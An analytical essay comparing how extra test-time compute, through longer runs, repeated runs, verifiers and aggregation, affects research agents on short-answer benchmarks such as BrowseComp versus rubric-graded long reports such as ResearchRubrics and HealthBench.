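# Does extra compute improve long research reports as it improves short, checkable answers?

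## Two kinds of research task and how each is scored

A research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads pages and writes an answer over many steps. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one under the name "Deep Research", and people use them for anything from finding one obscure fact to drafting a market study. An agent can use more compute on a query by running more searches, reading more pages, reasoning for longer, or repeating the whole task several times. Test-time compute is the usual name for the compute an agent uses to answer a query, as opposed to the compute its developer used to train the model.

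More test-time compute raises scores a good deal on questions with one short answer. It is harder to say whether the same is true for long reports, partly because reports have no answer key.

### A short answer that takes a long search

BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known collection of short-answer tasks. It has 1,266 questions, each with one brief correct answer. Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025) quote one in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*. The agent has to name a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father had worked in law enforcement for more than three decades.

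The question writers began with a known fact and added constraints until only that fact fitted, according to the appendix of *LakeQA* (2026), a later benchmark. They then made sure that up to five simple search queries did not turn up the answer and that the leading models of the time failed too. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writers added more constraints. The Korean counterpart, *K-BrowseComp* (2026), similarly requires questions that are hard to answer by direct search, are "easy to verify once the answer was found", and have a single answer that does not change over time.

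Nearly all the difficulty is in finding the relevant documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt 830 of the questions around a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so that every agent searches the same material. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 answered 35% of them correctly when it had to search with the better search tool, and 93% when it was given the relevant documents.

Scoring is quick. A model grader (a language model that scores another model's output) receives the question, the agent's response and the correct answer. Its instructions are to extract the final answer from the response and compare it with the correct answer, but not to "attempt to solve the problem" itself.

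An agent can do well on BrowseComp without ever writing more than a few words. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *RESEARCHRUBRICS* that short-answer benchmarks leave out the work of combining many sources into a long text. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) also warns that BrowseComp's questions and answers have spread through papers, leaderboards and logs, so a high score today may partly reflect leakage.

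### A report without an answer key

Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark, ResearchRubrics, from 101 open-ended requests. One is for an analysis of whether social media has done society more good or more harm. The writer must weigh the positive and negative effects in each main domain of society, with evidence from academic studies, journalism and case studies. No single fact settles the question, and two good reports could reach opposite conclusions. The reports are also long, averaging about 7,500 words for Gemini, 6,300 for ChatGPT and 1,800 for Perplexity.

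In place of a key, each request comes with a rubric, a list of 20 to 43 criteria against which a grader checks the report one by one. One expert drafts the request and the criteria, a second sends them back until satisfied, and a third makes the last adjustments. ("Expert" here means someone with a strong technical background and skill in designing tasks. It does not mean a specialist in the subject of the request.) Every criterion carries a weight between −5 and +5. For the social media request, three of them are:

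| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Identifies at least five domains of society | +5 |
| Mentions a policy or regulatory response in at least one domain | +3 |
| Makes blanket statements, especially about mental health, without citations | −4 |

The criteria can be mundane. EvalScope's *ResearchRubrics*, a documentation page for software that runs the benchmark, shows a request for a Washington itinerary for 4 July 2025. A plan earns 5 points for covering the day from 9 a.m. or earlier until at least 10 p.m., and loses 4 for listing events from another year.

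The grader returns a verdict *m* on each criterion: 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if partly, 0 if not. The score is the weighted sum of the verdicts, divided by the sum of the positive weights alone:

score = Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ (for *w*ᵢ > 0)

Sharma and colleagues work through the example of a report that names five domains, leaves out regulation and is graded "partly" on a criterion that penalizes uncited generalities. It scores 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 points out of a possible 8 on these three criteria. They also tried a stricter scheme that counts "partly" as "not", which removes the penalty and raises the report's score to 5. Across the whole benchmark, the stricter scheme lowers scores because most criteria are positive. Gemini's agent scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without. According to EvalScope, the public version of the grader gives no partial credit, so its scores are not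 directly comparable with the paper's partial-credit figures.

Two features of this design are important when varying compute. First, many criteria have a threshold, so a report that covers nine domains thoroughly earns the same 5 points as one that covers five adequately. Second, the grader must judge only by what is explicitly in the document, so it does not open the cited pages to see whether they support the text.

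*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) uses several scoring methods because long answers vary too much for string matching and questions about current events have no fixed truth to match. Its graders apply a yes/no checklist for coverage and presentation, count concrete errors for consistency, and compare two reports directly for depth of analysis. The checklists can give credit for false information. For example, one item for a market study is whether the report gives the market size for 2024 and 2025, and a wrong figure would satisfy it. Wang and colleagues also tried having a model give each report one overall rating, but dropped the idea because the ratings agreed with human judgments less than 60% of the time.

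DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 doctoral-level research problems, compares each report with a reference report. Its quality score, called RACE, is the report's grade divided by the sum of that grade and the reference's, so a report given the same grade as the reference scores 0.5.

### Longer runs and more runs

A run is one complete attempt, from query to final answer. Sequential spending makes a single run longer. For example, EvalScope by default stops an agent after 50 steps and has it write the report from whatever it has collected. Raising that limit would be sequential spending.

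Chen and colleagues give a clear case with short answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have three settings for reasoning effort, and with the better search tool the smaller model behaved as follows:

| Reasoning effort | Searches per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.9 | 13.4% |
| Medium | 13.6 | 29.9% |
| High | 23.9 | 34.6% |

Accuracy more than doubled between low and medium effort, then rose by less than five points with the next ten searches. The effort setting changes both how long the model reasons and how often it searches, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, but accuracy clearly rises with effort. The number of searches alone is also a poor measure of effort. When Chen and colleagues replaced an old keyword-matching search tool with a modern one, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 56% to 70% even though it searched slightly less.

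A system can use extra compute in parallel by running the same query several times independently. The user wants one answer, so the system then either chooses one of the finished outputs (selection) or writes a new one using material from several runs (synthesis).

Selection is usually measured against pass@K, the score an agent would get if the best of its K runs were always chosen. If runs are independent and each answers a question correctly with probability *p*, pass@K for that question is 1 − (1 − *p*)^K. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time would have at least one right answer among eight runs 83% of the time. Applying this formula to the average success rate on a whole benchmark overestimates pass@K, because questions differ in difficulty. If the agent gets half of the questions right 40% of the time and never gets the other half right, a single run still averages 20%, but pass@8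 cannot exceed 50%.

Reports aren't marked right or wrong, so pass@K for reports is the highest score among the K reports. If a grader gives the same report different scores on different readings, the highest of eight scores is partly luck. A report synthesized from the K reports can also score higher than pass@K. For example, if one report covers the regulation of social media and another covers its economics, a merged report could cover both and outscore either.

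### Checking with the key and without it

"Easy to check" has two meanings that writers on this subject tend not to distinguish. A scorer can check any short answer by comparing it with the answer key, but an agent in the middle of a run has no key and must check its answer against the clues. For a candidate television series, it must find the cast list, look up where the actors were born, and find out what their fathers did for a living. Some of these facts take a minute to find, but others may not be on any page the agent can reach, and a clue like "short-lived" is a matter of opinion.

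The construction of BrowseComp-Plus gives a rough idea of how often an agent can do this, since Chen and colleagues needed documents to support every clue. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its correct answer and told it to find the evidence. For 124 of the 1,266 questions, it returned nothing usable. They dropped another 137 because at least one cited page did not exist or would not download. Human annotators reviewed the remaining 1,005 and searched for at least 20 minutes where the evidence fell short. After this review, 830 questions remained, about two thirds of the original set.

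This does not measure the share of questions that an agent can check. Formatting errors and download failures caused some of the losses, and the researchers removed 42 questions that depend on Google Maps distances, which an agent with access to the maps could look up. But o3 and the annotators knew the answer from the start, while an agent without the key must also spend effort on candidates that turn out to be wrong.

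Sometimes the answer key conflicts with the evidence. One BrowseComp question is about a book whose author later returned to acting, but Chen and colleagues found that the author and the actor were two people with the same name. A careful agent would reject the answer in the key. Another question is about the username of the person who wrote a story on an internet forum. The story is credited to three usernames, but the key lists only one of them.

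How much parallel runs help depends on whether the agent can check answers without the key. Eight runs on the television question might produce five different series. If the agent can test each one against the clues, it keeps the one that fits, and its score moves towards pass@8. Otherwise it has to use a weaker method, such as choosing the most common answer or the one with the highest reported confidence.

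How closely an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy varies by model. Chen and colleagues had their agents state how sure they were and measured calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With the same search tool, calibration error was 9% for GPT-5 and 55% for gpt-4.1. The larger gpt-oss model's accuracy rose from 25% to 43% as its reasoning effort rose from low to high, but its calibration error stayed at about 40% throughout.

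For reports, even these fallbacks are mostly unavailable. No two of eight reports on social media will be identical, so an agent cannot pick the most common one. It can check individual statements against the pages they cite, but that does not show in which report the evidence is weighed best. A rubric would help, but in ordinary use there isn't one. Extra runs can therefore improve a report only if some grader can recognize the better draft, or if a writer can combine several drafts without losing their strengths.

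### Why a curve might go flat

As an agent's compute budget grows, its measured report score may rise at first and then saturate, meaning that more compute adds little or nothing to the score. Saturation could happen in at least three ways.

The reports may really have stopped improving. More searching helps only if the problem was missing pages. It was for gpt-4.1 on BrowseComp, but Sharma and colleagues found that 45–50% of all failures on their rubrics were failures to meet unstated requirements or to combine information. Reading a hundred more pages would not obviously fix either kind of failure, and might make combining the information harder.

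It may also be that the reports kept improving but the grader could not detect it. The five-domain criterion does not distinguish adequate coverage from excellent coverage. Graders that give overall ratings have a different problem. Wang and colleagues noticed that once a model had formed a good impression of a report, it rarely checked the details and so missed errors. A grader that misses errors will also fail to reward a report for removing them.

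Extra compute may also improve a report in some ways and worsen it in others. For example, a longer draft on social media might gain 3 points for a passage on regulation but lose 4 for sweeping, uncited claims about teenagers. The total would fall by a point even though the draft adds something useful. Sharma and colleagues' figures suggest a similar trade-off between products. Gemini's reports had 111 citations with 81% accuracy, while Perplexity's had 31 with 90%. That is about 90 accurate citations and 21 inaccurate ones for Gemini, against 28 and 3 for Perplexity. These are two different systems, so the comparison cannot show what happens when one agent uses more compute.

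Different evidence would distinguish these explanations. If the reports have stopped improving, expert readers who don't know how much compute each report used should see no difference between those made with less compute and those made with more. If the grader is at fault, the experts should see a difference. If gains on some criteria are cancelling out losses on others, the scores for each criterion should show this, but the total score alone would hide it.

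## Short answers: why checking is cheap and extra runs pay

*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) uses BrowseComp to test how much extra runs help when an agent can check its own answers. "Asymmetric verification" means checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. For example, a Sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve but only a minute or two to check.

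### Finding a game and checking a game

In one BrowseComp question, the agent has to name a video game released in 1992. The first game in the series appeared in a famous record book and in an Australian photographer's publication, the third inspired a "legacy sequel", and the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub.

These clues give the agent little to search for. Some page about the fifth game probably mentions the Chinese dub, but the agent needs the name of the series to find it. Once it has a candidate series, it can use the name to look up the release year, the record book and the dub one at a time, and reject the candidate if any clue clearly fails.

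Zeng and colleagues compared finding an answer with checking one by counting how many times the agent called its search tool. On BrowseComp, the open-source model GLM-4.5 needed an average of 75.3 calls to find a candidate answer and 18.0 to check one. The gap was smaller for K2, another open-source model, which needed an average of 27.8 calls to find an answer and 11.2 to check it.

Some short answers are as hard to check as they are to find. To find the maximum context length of OpenAI's codex-1 agent as of 18 May 2025, an agent has to locate a page that gives the number, and it has to locate the same page to check the answer "192k". This question comes from the xbench-DeepSearch benchmark. On that benchmark, the most common answer among eight GLM-4.5 runs was right 67.6% of the time, and adding a checking step raised this only to 68.0%.

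### Making one run longer

In Zeng and colleagues' simple agent, the model reasons at each step and then either calls the search tool or gives a final answer. The tool uses a second model to read the search results, open pages if needed and return the relevant information, so counting tool calls leaves out a good deal of compute. The second model's quality also affects accuracy. When the researchers replaced K2 in this role with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.5's accuracy fell from 19% to 12% with a similar number of calls.

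Raising the limit on tool calls did little, because the agents usually stopped well before reaching it. Zeng and colleagues then tried "budget forcing". After the agent answered, they told it that it had, for example, 50 more calls and encouraged it to try a different approach. One round of this more than doubled GLM-4.5's tool use and raised its accuracy from 19% to 27%. The open-source model Qwen3 went from 8% to 18% over several rounds. Further rounds eventually lowered accuracy, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of reasoning coherently over a very long run. They used a random sample of 100 questions, so GLM-4.5's gain amounts to eight questions and its exact size is uncertain.

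Newer models seem to handle long runs better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) plots BrowseComp accuracy against the total number of tokens the agent may use. Whenever the agent's working text reaches 50,000 tokens, the agent summarizes the earlier material and continues from the summary, so a run can be much longer than the model's context window. Accuracy rose as the total token limit increased from 1 million to 10 million. The model didn't use its full allowance on most questions, and the improvement came from the very hard ones. Opus 4.5 also improved with a higher limit, but the older Sonnet 4.5 did not.

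Opus 4.6 scored about 84% as a single agent and 86.6% when a coordinating agent delegated the searching to other agents. The next release, Opus 4.7, scored 79.3% with a limit of 10 million tokens, compared with 83.7% for Opus 4.6 at the same limit, according to the technology site All Things How.

Anthropic also varied the token limit and reasoning effort on DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 questions that each call for a complete list of answers. These questions are a little closer to a report because an agent can be partly right, but they still have an answer key. The score, F1, penalizes both missing and wrong items. Opus 4.6 reached 91.3% as a single agent and 92.5% with several agents working together. By July 2026 Opus 5 had reached 95.0%, according to claudefa.st, an unofficial site about Anthropic's models. At that level, scores may stop rising much with extra compute simply because few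 points are left to gain.

### Choosing among several runs

GLM-4.5 was right on 16% of questions with one run, but at least one of 32 runs was right on 67% (pass@32). For K2, at least one of 16 runs was right on about 34% of questions (pass@16), but choosing the most common answer gave the right one on only about 12%.

Zeng and colleagues therefore turned the same agent into a verifier by changing its instructions. The verifier lists the conditions in the question, searches for evidence on each, and reports the share it could confirm. The system then either keeps the answer with the highest score or holds a vote in which each run counts in proportion to its score. These are the results for GLM-4.5 on BrowseComp in the October 2025 version of the paper:

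| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run | 19% |
| One run, extended once | 27% |
| Most common answer of 8 runs | 35.7% |
| Most common answer of 32 runs | 40.8% |
| 8 runs, votes weighted by the verifier | 45% |
| GLM-4.5 Heavy | 54% |

Going from 8 to 32 runs took about 560 extra tool calls and gained five points. Keeping the 8 runs and adding the verifier took about 100 extra calls and gained nine. The runs in this comparison were fairly short, at about 23 calls each (560 calls over 24 runs), while the eight checks took about 12 each. A check therefore took about half as many calls as a run here, rather than a quarter. Even if checks had been as long as runs and every call had cost the same, eight checks would have cost less than 24 more runs and helped more.

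Zeng and colleagues call a model "Heavy" when it combines all of these methods. For GLM-4.5 Heavy, they made 32 runs, extended each one, and had the verifier check each answer four times. It scored 54.0%, close to the 51.5% they list for OpenAI's Deep Research. At this scale, verification was no longer a small addition to the compute. If the averages of 75.3 calls per run and 18.0 per check hold, the 32 runs took about 2,400 calls and the 128 checks took about 2,300.

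Tongyi-DeepResearch, a model designed for long searches, improved from 43.0% to 69.0% in its Heavy version, which used 16 runs. The model did not work well as a verifier, so GLM-4.5 did the checking. Some of the 26-point gain may therefore come from adding a second model.

The stated maximum gain differs between versions of the paper. The October 2025 abstract gives "up to 27" points, but the results table in the same version shows a gain of 35 for GLM-4.5. The 27-point figure would fit a comparison with the extended single run, which scored 27%. The ICLR 2026 abstract gives a maximum of 20 points, but the Heavy scores of 54.0% and 69.0% are unchanged. I would trust the scores more than the maximum gain in either abstract.

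### Checking one clue at a time

Wrong answers often meet many of a question's requirements. In *FineVerify*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at five wrong answers from each of two models. GPT-5-mini judged that its wrong answers met 43% of the requirements, and Gemini-3-flash judged that its own met 81%. Human reviewers agreed with about 96% of the models' judgments across correct and incorrect answers, so most of these partial matches were probably real.

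Their selection method, FineVerify, has the model split the question into sub-questions once and then test every candidate against that list. For the 1992 game, one sub-question might be whether the fifth game in the series was the first with a Chinese dub. The model searches for evidence and marks each sub-question "supported", "contradicted" or "not found". A candidate's score is the share marked "supported", and the search ends early if a candidate gets a perfect score. Zeng and colleagues' verifier also checks each condition, but it writes a new list for each candidate and reports a single number, which makes scores harder to compare.

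Zhao and colleagues tested several ways of using four runs on four short-answer benchmarks, including BrowseComp-Plus and DeepSearchQA. The average accuracies were:

| Method | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 59.2% | 71.3% |
| Most common answer | 60.1% | 73.1% |
| Answer with the highest stated confidence | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| Synthesis from all four answers | 66.3% | 76.8% |
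| FineVerify | 67.4% | 76.9% |

FineVerify gained 8.2 points over a single run with GPT-5-mini and 5.6 with Gemini-3-flash, but simpler methods achieved most of that gain. Picking the answer with the highest confidence rating from GPT-5-mini came within 1.6 points of FineVerify, and synthesis did about as well as FineVerify with Gemini-3-flash. With GPT-5-mini, however, FineVerify cost less than synthesis.

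FineVerify's advantage grew with more runs. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5-mini rose from 49.5% with one run to 70.0% with 16 runs and FineVerify. Choosing the most common answer barely helped at any number of runs, and synthesis stopped improving between 12 and 16 runs. Zhao and colleagues used 200 questions and corrected ten of them after FineVerify flagged possible errors and human reviewers confirmed them. The corrections could slightly favour their method, but they would not explain a gain of 20 points.

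The method relies more on missing evidence than on contrary evidence. Of 60 checks on GPT-5-mini's wrong answers, 31 returned "not found" and only 3 returned "contradicted". When the researchers treated "not found" as "supported", accuracy with four runs fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, almost the same as with a single run. Missing evidence is informative on BrowseComp because the right answer should have support for every clue. A report's overall judgment has no list of clues to check it against, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that long reports may need a different kind of verification.

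### When a compute limit hides ability

*More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates how long a cybersecurity task today's best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The estimate rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. A low token limit also makes progress look slower, since the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

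These tasks have a clear test of success, as BrowseComp questions do. The fuller study behind the post also includes a benchmark without a single correct answer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than published evaluations usually allow. Three of their benchmarks started from fairly small budgets:

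| Benchmark | Scored by | Usual and tested budgets | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Running code | 1M and 10M tokens | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer key | 64,000 and 5M tokens | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Physicians' rubrics | 16,000 and 10M tokens | 0.3 |

In HealthBench, models reply in free text to conversations about health. It is the closest of these benchmarks to a report task, and every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

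That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam either, and they still gained 8.3 points without being told whether their answers were right. The HealthBench curve could also be flat because McFadyen and colleagues graded the answers with GPT-4o-mini, a small and by then old model that may have missed improvements a physician would have noticed. Because the models had no search tool, we can learn little from the result about whether more searching would have improved the answers.

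The flat curve also leaves out some improvement. Models could submit an answer, revise it and submit again, and each run received the score of its best submission. On HealthBench, the share of runs that scored above a fixed threshold rose by 14 percentage points between the first submission and the best one, with most of the gain in the first three submissions. The models presumably made most of these revisions within the first 16,000 tokens, and the table counts only gains after that point.

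Scoring by the best submission assumes that someone can identify it. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored the first or last submission in runs without feedback, scores fell more on HealthBench than on any other benchmark, because models often wrote a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

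## The same agents on both kinds of task, with up to eight parallel runs

The AISI comparison did not control for differences in the benchmarks' tools, token budgets and graders. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, come closer to a direct test. They had the same three models attempt short-answer tasks and rubric-graded tasks up to eight times each, and compared several ways of turning the runs into one answer.

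The paper's own method, AggAgent, beat a single run on every benchmark with every model. With MiniMax-M2.5, the largest of the three models, eight runs raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 50.2% to 71.3%. On ResearchRubrics, they raised the score from 40.0% to 45.4%, and the first two runs produced more than half of that gain. These figures suggest that reports stop benefiting from extra runs sooner than short answers do, but the results for the other two models are less clear.

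### Lists of answers and medical conversations

Four of the six benchmarks have answer keys: BrowseComp, BrowseComp-Plus, DeepSearchQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields.

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can compile a complete list. One question asks for every country with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, using World Bank data for 2023. Other questions have a single answer. For a list, the agent must decide when to stop searching, and failing to find another country does not prove that there isn't one.

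Gupta and colleagues rank systems by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of listed items that are correct) with recall *R* (the share of correct items that the agent listed):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An agent that lists nine of the ten correct countries and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95. Lee and colleagues would give the same answer zero, because they count a list only if it matches the key exactly. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent averaged an F1 of 81.9%, but its answer was exactly right on only 66.1% of questions. On another 10.3%, it included every correct item but also added something wrong.

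The two rubric-graded benchmarks are ResearchRubrics, which has 101 report requests, and HealthBench-Hard. HealthBench-Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations from HealthBench, each with its own criteria, according to *RubricsTree* (2026). The full HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, or about ten criteria per conversation, according to Liu and Liu (2025) in *Dissecting HealthBench*. Most conversations are synthetic, and they average only 108 words. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, so a bad enough answer scores below zero, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025).

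HealthBench-Hard is only partly a report task. Lee and colleagues' agents could search the web, unlike the models in the AISI study, and had to write a full answer with citations. But their output averaged about 1,700 tokens, compared with 3,900 to 4,700 on ResearchRubrics, so ResearchRubrics is the better guide to long reports.

The three models were GLM-4.7-Flash, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5, all with open weights. Each run could use up to 100 tool calls. To limit costs, Lee and colleagues used all 101 ResearchRubrics requests but only 100 HealthBench-Hard conversations, 155 HLE questions and 150 questions from each of the other benchmarks.

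### Turning several runs into one answer

Voting needs different runs to produce the same answer, so Lee and colleagues did not use it on reports or on lists.

Keeping the output with the highest stated confidence works on any task. A cruder rule is to keep the output of the run with the fewest tool calls. On BrowseComp, an agent that finishes quickly has often found the answer, while one that keeps searching may not be making progress.

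In synthesis from final answers, the model reads all the finished outputs, but not the evidence behind them, and writes a new one. If six runs name one television series and two name another, the final answers may not show that only one of the eight agents opened a page with the cast list. Eight complete runs are too long for the model to read at once. Summarizing each run first makes them short enough, but it loses detail and added 41% to the cost of eight runs.

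AggAgent uses the same model again, this time with tools for reading the runs. It starts with the question and a note of how many steps, tokens and tool calls each run took, and then has four tools:

- One returns the final output of any or all runs.
- One searches a run for keywords and lists the best-matching steps.
- One shows up to five consecutive steps in full, including the text that the search tool returned.
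- One submits the new answer.

AggAgent cannot search the web itself. It is instructed to trust tool results over the agent's conclusions from them, and not to treat agreement among runs as strong evidence. For reports, it must also cover every important aspect that any run covered and use the best treatment of each. Because it reads selectively, it added only 5.7% to the cost of eight runs.

### Do report scores level off sooner?

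These are AggAgent's scores in percent. The first column of figures is the average score of a single run without AggAgent, and the last is pass@8, the score of a perfect selector.

| Benchmark | Model | 1 run | 2 runs | 4 runs | 8 runs | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | GLM | 27.4 | 37.8 | 45.8 | 56.0 | 58.7 |
| | Qwen | 40.3 | 48.9 | 56.2 | 62.7 | 67.3 |
| | MiniMax | 50.2 | 60.2 | 67.3 | 71.3 | 73.3 |
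| BrowseComp-Plus | GLM | 49.1 | 58.4 | 66.2 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| | Qwen | 58.7 | 66.4 | 71.3 | 74.7 | 79.3 |
| | MiniMax | 64.2 | 71.1 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| HLE | GLM | 25.0 | 31.4 | 32.5 | 37.4 | 51.0 |
| | Qwen | 39.4 | 45.8 | 51.4 | 54.2 | 67.1 |
| | MiniMax | 45.7 | 52.9 | 57.0 | 60.0 | 72.3 |
| DeepSearchQA | GLM | 32.4 | 40.4 | 42.0 | 49.3 | 64.0 |
| | Qwen | 49.3 | 55.6 | 59.6 | 66.0 | 76.7 |
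| | MiniMax | 54.4 | 57.3 | 63.8 | 65.3 | 82.7 |
| HealthBench-Hard | GLM | 8.7 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| | Qwen | 12.9 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 40.7 |
| | MiniMax | 9.7 | 19.3 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 39.0 |
| ResearchRubrics | GLM | 37.5 | 41.3 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| | Qwen | 40.5 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 49.4 | 51.0 |
| | MiniMax | 40.0 | 43.2 | 45.0 | 45.4 | 49.7 |

The gains on different benchmarks are in different units. One point on BrowseComp means the agent answered another 1% of the questions correctly. One point on ResearchRubrics means the average report earned another 1% of the available rubric points. On a rubric with 90 points, MiniMax's gain of 5.4 percentage points is worth about one more criterion of the highest weight. A gain four times as large on BrowseComp therefore doesn't mean that the answers improved four times as much as the reports did.

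Two ratios allow a fairer comparison. The first is the share of the gain from eight runs that was already present with two. It would be 33% if every doubling of the number of runs added the same number of points, and a higher figure means that the gains came early. The second is the share of the headroom (the distance from the single-run score to 100%) that eight runs closed.

| Benchmark | Gain already present at two runs (GLM, Qwen, MiniMax) | Headroom closed by eight runs (GLM, Qwen, MiniMax) |
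|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 36%, 39%, 47% | 39%, 38%, 42% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 42%, 49%, 53% | 44%, 39%, 37% |
| HLE | 52%, 44%, 50% | 17%, 24%, 26% |
| DeepSearchQA | 47%, 38%, 27% | 25%, 33%, 24% |
| HealthBench-Hard | 82%, 80%, 65% | 21%, 17%, 16% |
| ResearchRubrics | 49%, 45%, 59% | 13%, 15%, 9% |

On HealthBench-Hard, the gains levelled off early. Two runs gave most of the improvement with every model, and going from four to eight runs added 2.6 points with GLM and almost nothing with the other two models.

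The evidence for this is much weaker on ResearchRubrics. Going from four to eight runs added only half a point for MiniMax, but 1.6 points for GLM and 2.8 for Qwen. Qwen gained more from that doubling than from going from two runs to four. For GLM and Qwen, two runs produced about the same share of the total gain as on HLE or BrowseComp-Plus.

With every model, extra runs close a smaller share of the gap to 100% on ResearchRubrics than on the other benchmarks. However, this measure assumes that a report could score 100%, which may be unrealistic because even the best of eight reports averages about 50%.

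### The missing control

The single-run column contains reports as the agents wrote them, while every other column contains reports that AggAgent wrote afterwards. Lee and colleagues did not have AggAgent rewrite a single run, so some of the improvement from one run to two may come from the rewriting, with its instructions about completeness, rather than from the second run.

Results on HealthBench-Hard give some reason to suspect this. With two GLM runs, AggAgent scored 24.5%, while always picking the better run would have scored only 21.3%. With Qwen, AggAgent was also slightly ahead, at 25.0% against 24.5%. By the grader's scores, then, the new answers were on average better than the better of the two originals. AggAgent may have combined the strengths of both, or redrafting either one may have been enough.

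Rewriting does not always help. With two runs, synthesis from final answers gave GLM 33.8% on ResearchRubrics, nearly four points below a single report that had not been rewritten. Synthesis from summaries lowered GLM's HealthBench-Hard score to below zero. But these methods used a different prompt from AggAgent's, so their results are weak evidence of how AggAgent would perform with one run. The difference in prompts also makes it hard to tell how much of AggAgent's advantage over them on reports comes from its tools.

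Comparing two runs with eight avoids the problem, since AggAgent wrote the final text in both cases:

| Benchmark | Points gained from two runs to eight | Share of the remaining headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 11 to 18 | 27–29% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6 to 13 | 22–31% |
| DeepSearchQA | 8 to 10 | 15–23% |
| HLE | 6 to 8 | 9–15% |
| ResearchRubrics | 2 to 5 | 4–9% |
| HealthBench-Hard | 3 to 5 | 4–6% |

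The ranges cover the three models. In this comparison, extra runs help least on the two rubric-graded benchmarks. This is good evidence that the gains are smaller there, but not necessarily that they stop earlier.

Eight runs also involved much less searching on the rubric-graded tasks than on BrowseComp. MiniMax averaged 53 tool calls per run on BrowseComp, 20 on ResearchRubrics and 8 on HealthBench-Hard. At the prices Lee and colleagues used, eight runs cost about 50 cents on BrowseComp, 22 cents on ResearchRubrics and 10 cents on HealthBench-Hard. The agents could have made up to 100 calls per run, but on the report tasks they usually stopped long before that.

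Keeping the run with the fewest tool calls raised GLM's score on BrowseComp from 27.4% to 41.3%, but it lowered all three models' scores on ResearchRubrics by 0.9 to 2.3 points. The shorter runs seem to have produced slightly worse reports. This is weak evidence that more searching helps reports, because the differences are small and the agents chose how long to search.

Extra runs may also repeat one another. When a system merges independent runs after they finish, performance levels off, which *Argus* (2026) attributes to overlapping evidence. The paper's own system gives each new searcher a specific gap to fill, and its performance kept rising up to 64 searchers. Overlap could explain the small gains on ResearchRubrics, but Lee and colleagues did not measure how much their runs overlapped.

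Using a model that writes better made little difference. When Lee and colleagues had MiniMax combine GLM's eight runs, the ResearchRubrics score rose from 45.3% to 46.1% and the HealthBench-Hard score fell from 28.0% to 26.7%.

All of these differences come from small samples. MiniMax's four-point gain on BrowseComp between four and eight runs amounts to six questions. Qwen's single-run score on HealthBench-Hard had a standard deviation of about six points across runs, so although its measured score barely changed, from 28.0% to 28.1%, the real change could easily be a gain or loss of a point or two. Lee and colleagues also had only one set of eight runs per task, so they could not check the eight-run scores against a repeat.

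### Why short-answer scores slow down too

Even with an answer key and a perfect selector, each new run usually adds less than the one before. GLM got 27.4% of BrowseComp questions right in a single run. If all the questions were equally hard for it, its pass@8 would be:

1 − (1 − 0.274)^8 ≈ 0.92

GLM found the answer to 58.7% of the 150 questions at least once in eight runs. It missed the other 62, while the formula predicts that it would miss about 12.

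GLM's scores don't fit a model in which some questions are impossible for it and the rest are equally hard. Let *s* be the share of questions that GLM can solve and *p* its chance of solving one of them in a single run. The single-run score gives *sp* = 0.274, and the measured pass@2 of 37.9% gives *sp*(2 − *p*) = 0.379. Dividing the second equation by the first gives 2 − *p* ≈ 1.38, so *p* is about 0.62 and *s* about 0.44. Under this model, GLM could never score above about 44%, however many runs it had, but it reached 58.7% with eight.

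So the questions must vary a good deal in difficulty. GLM gets some right almost every time and others perhaps once in ten attempts. The first few runs solve most of the easy questions, and later runs add ones it rarely gets right. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that once the easy problems are solved, each further one often takes exponentially more compute.

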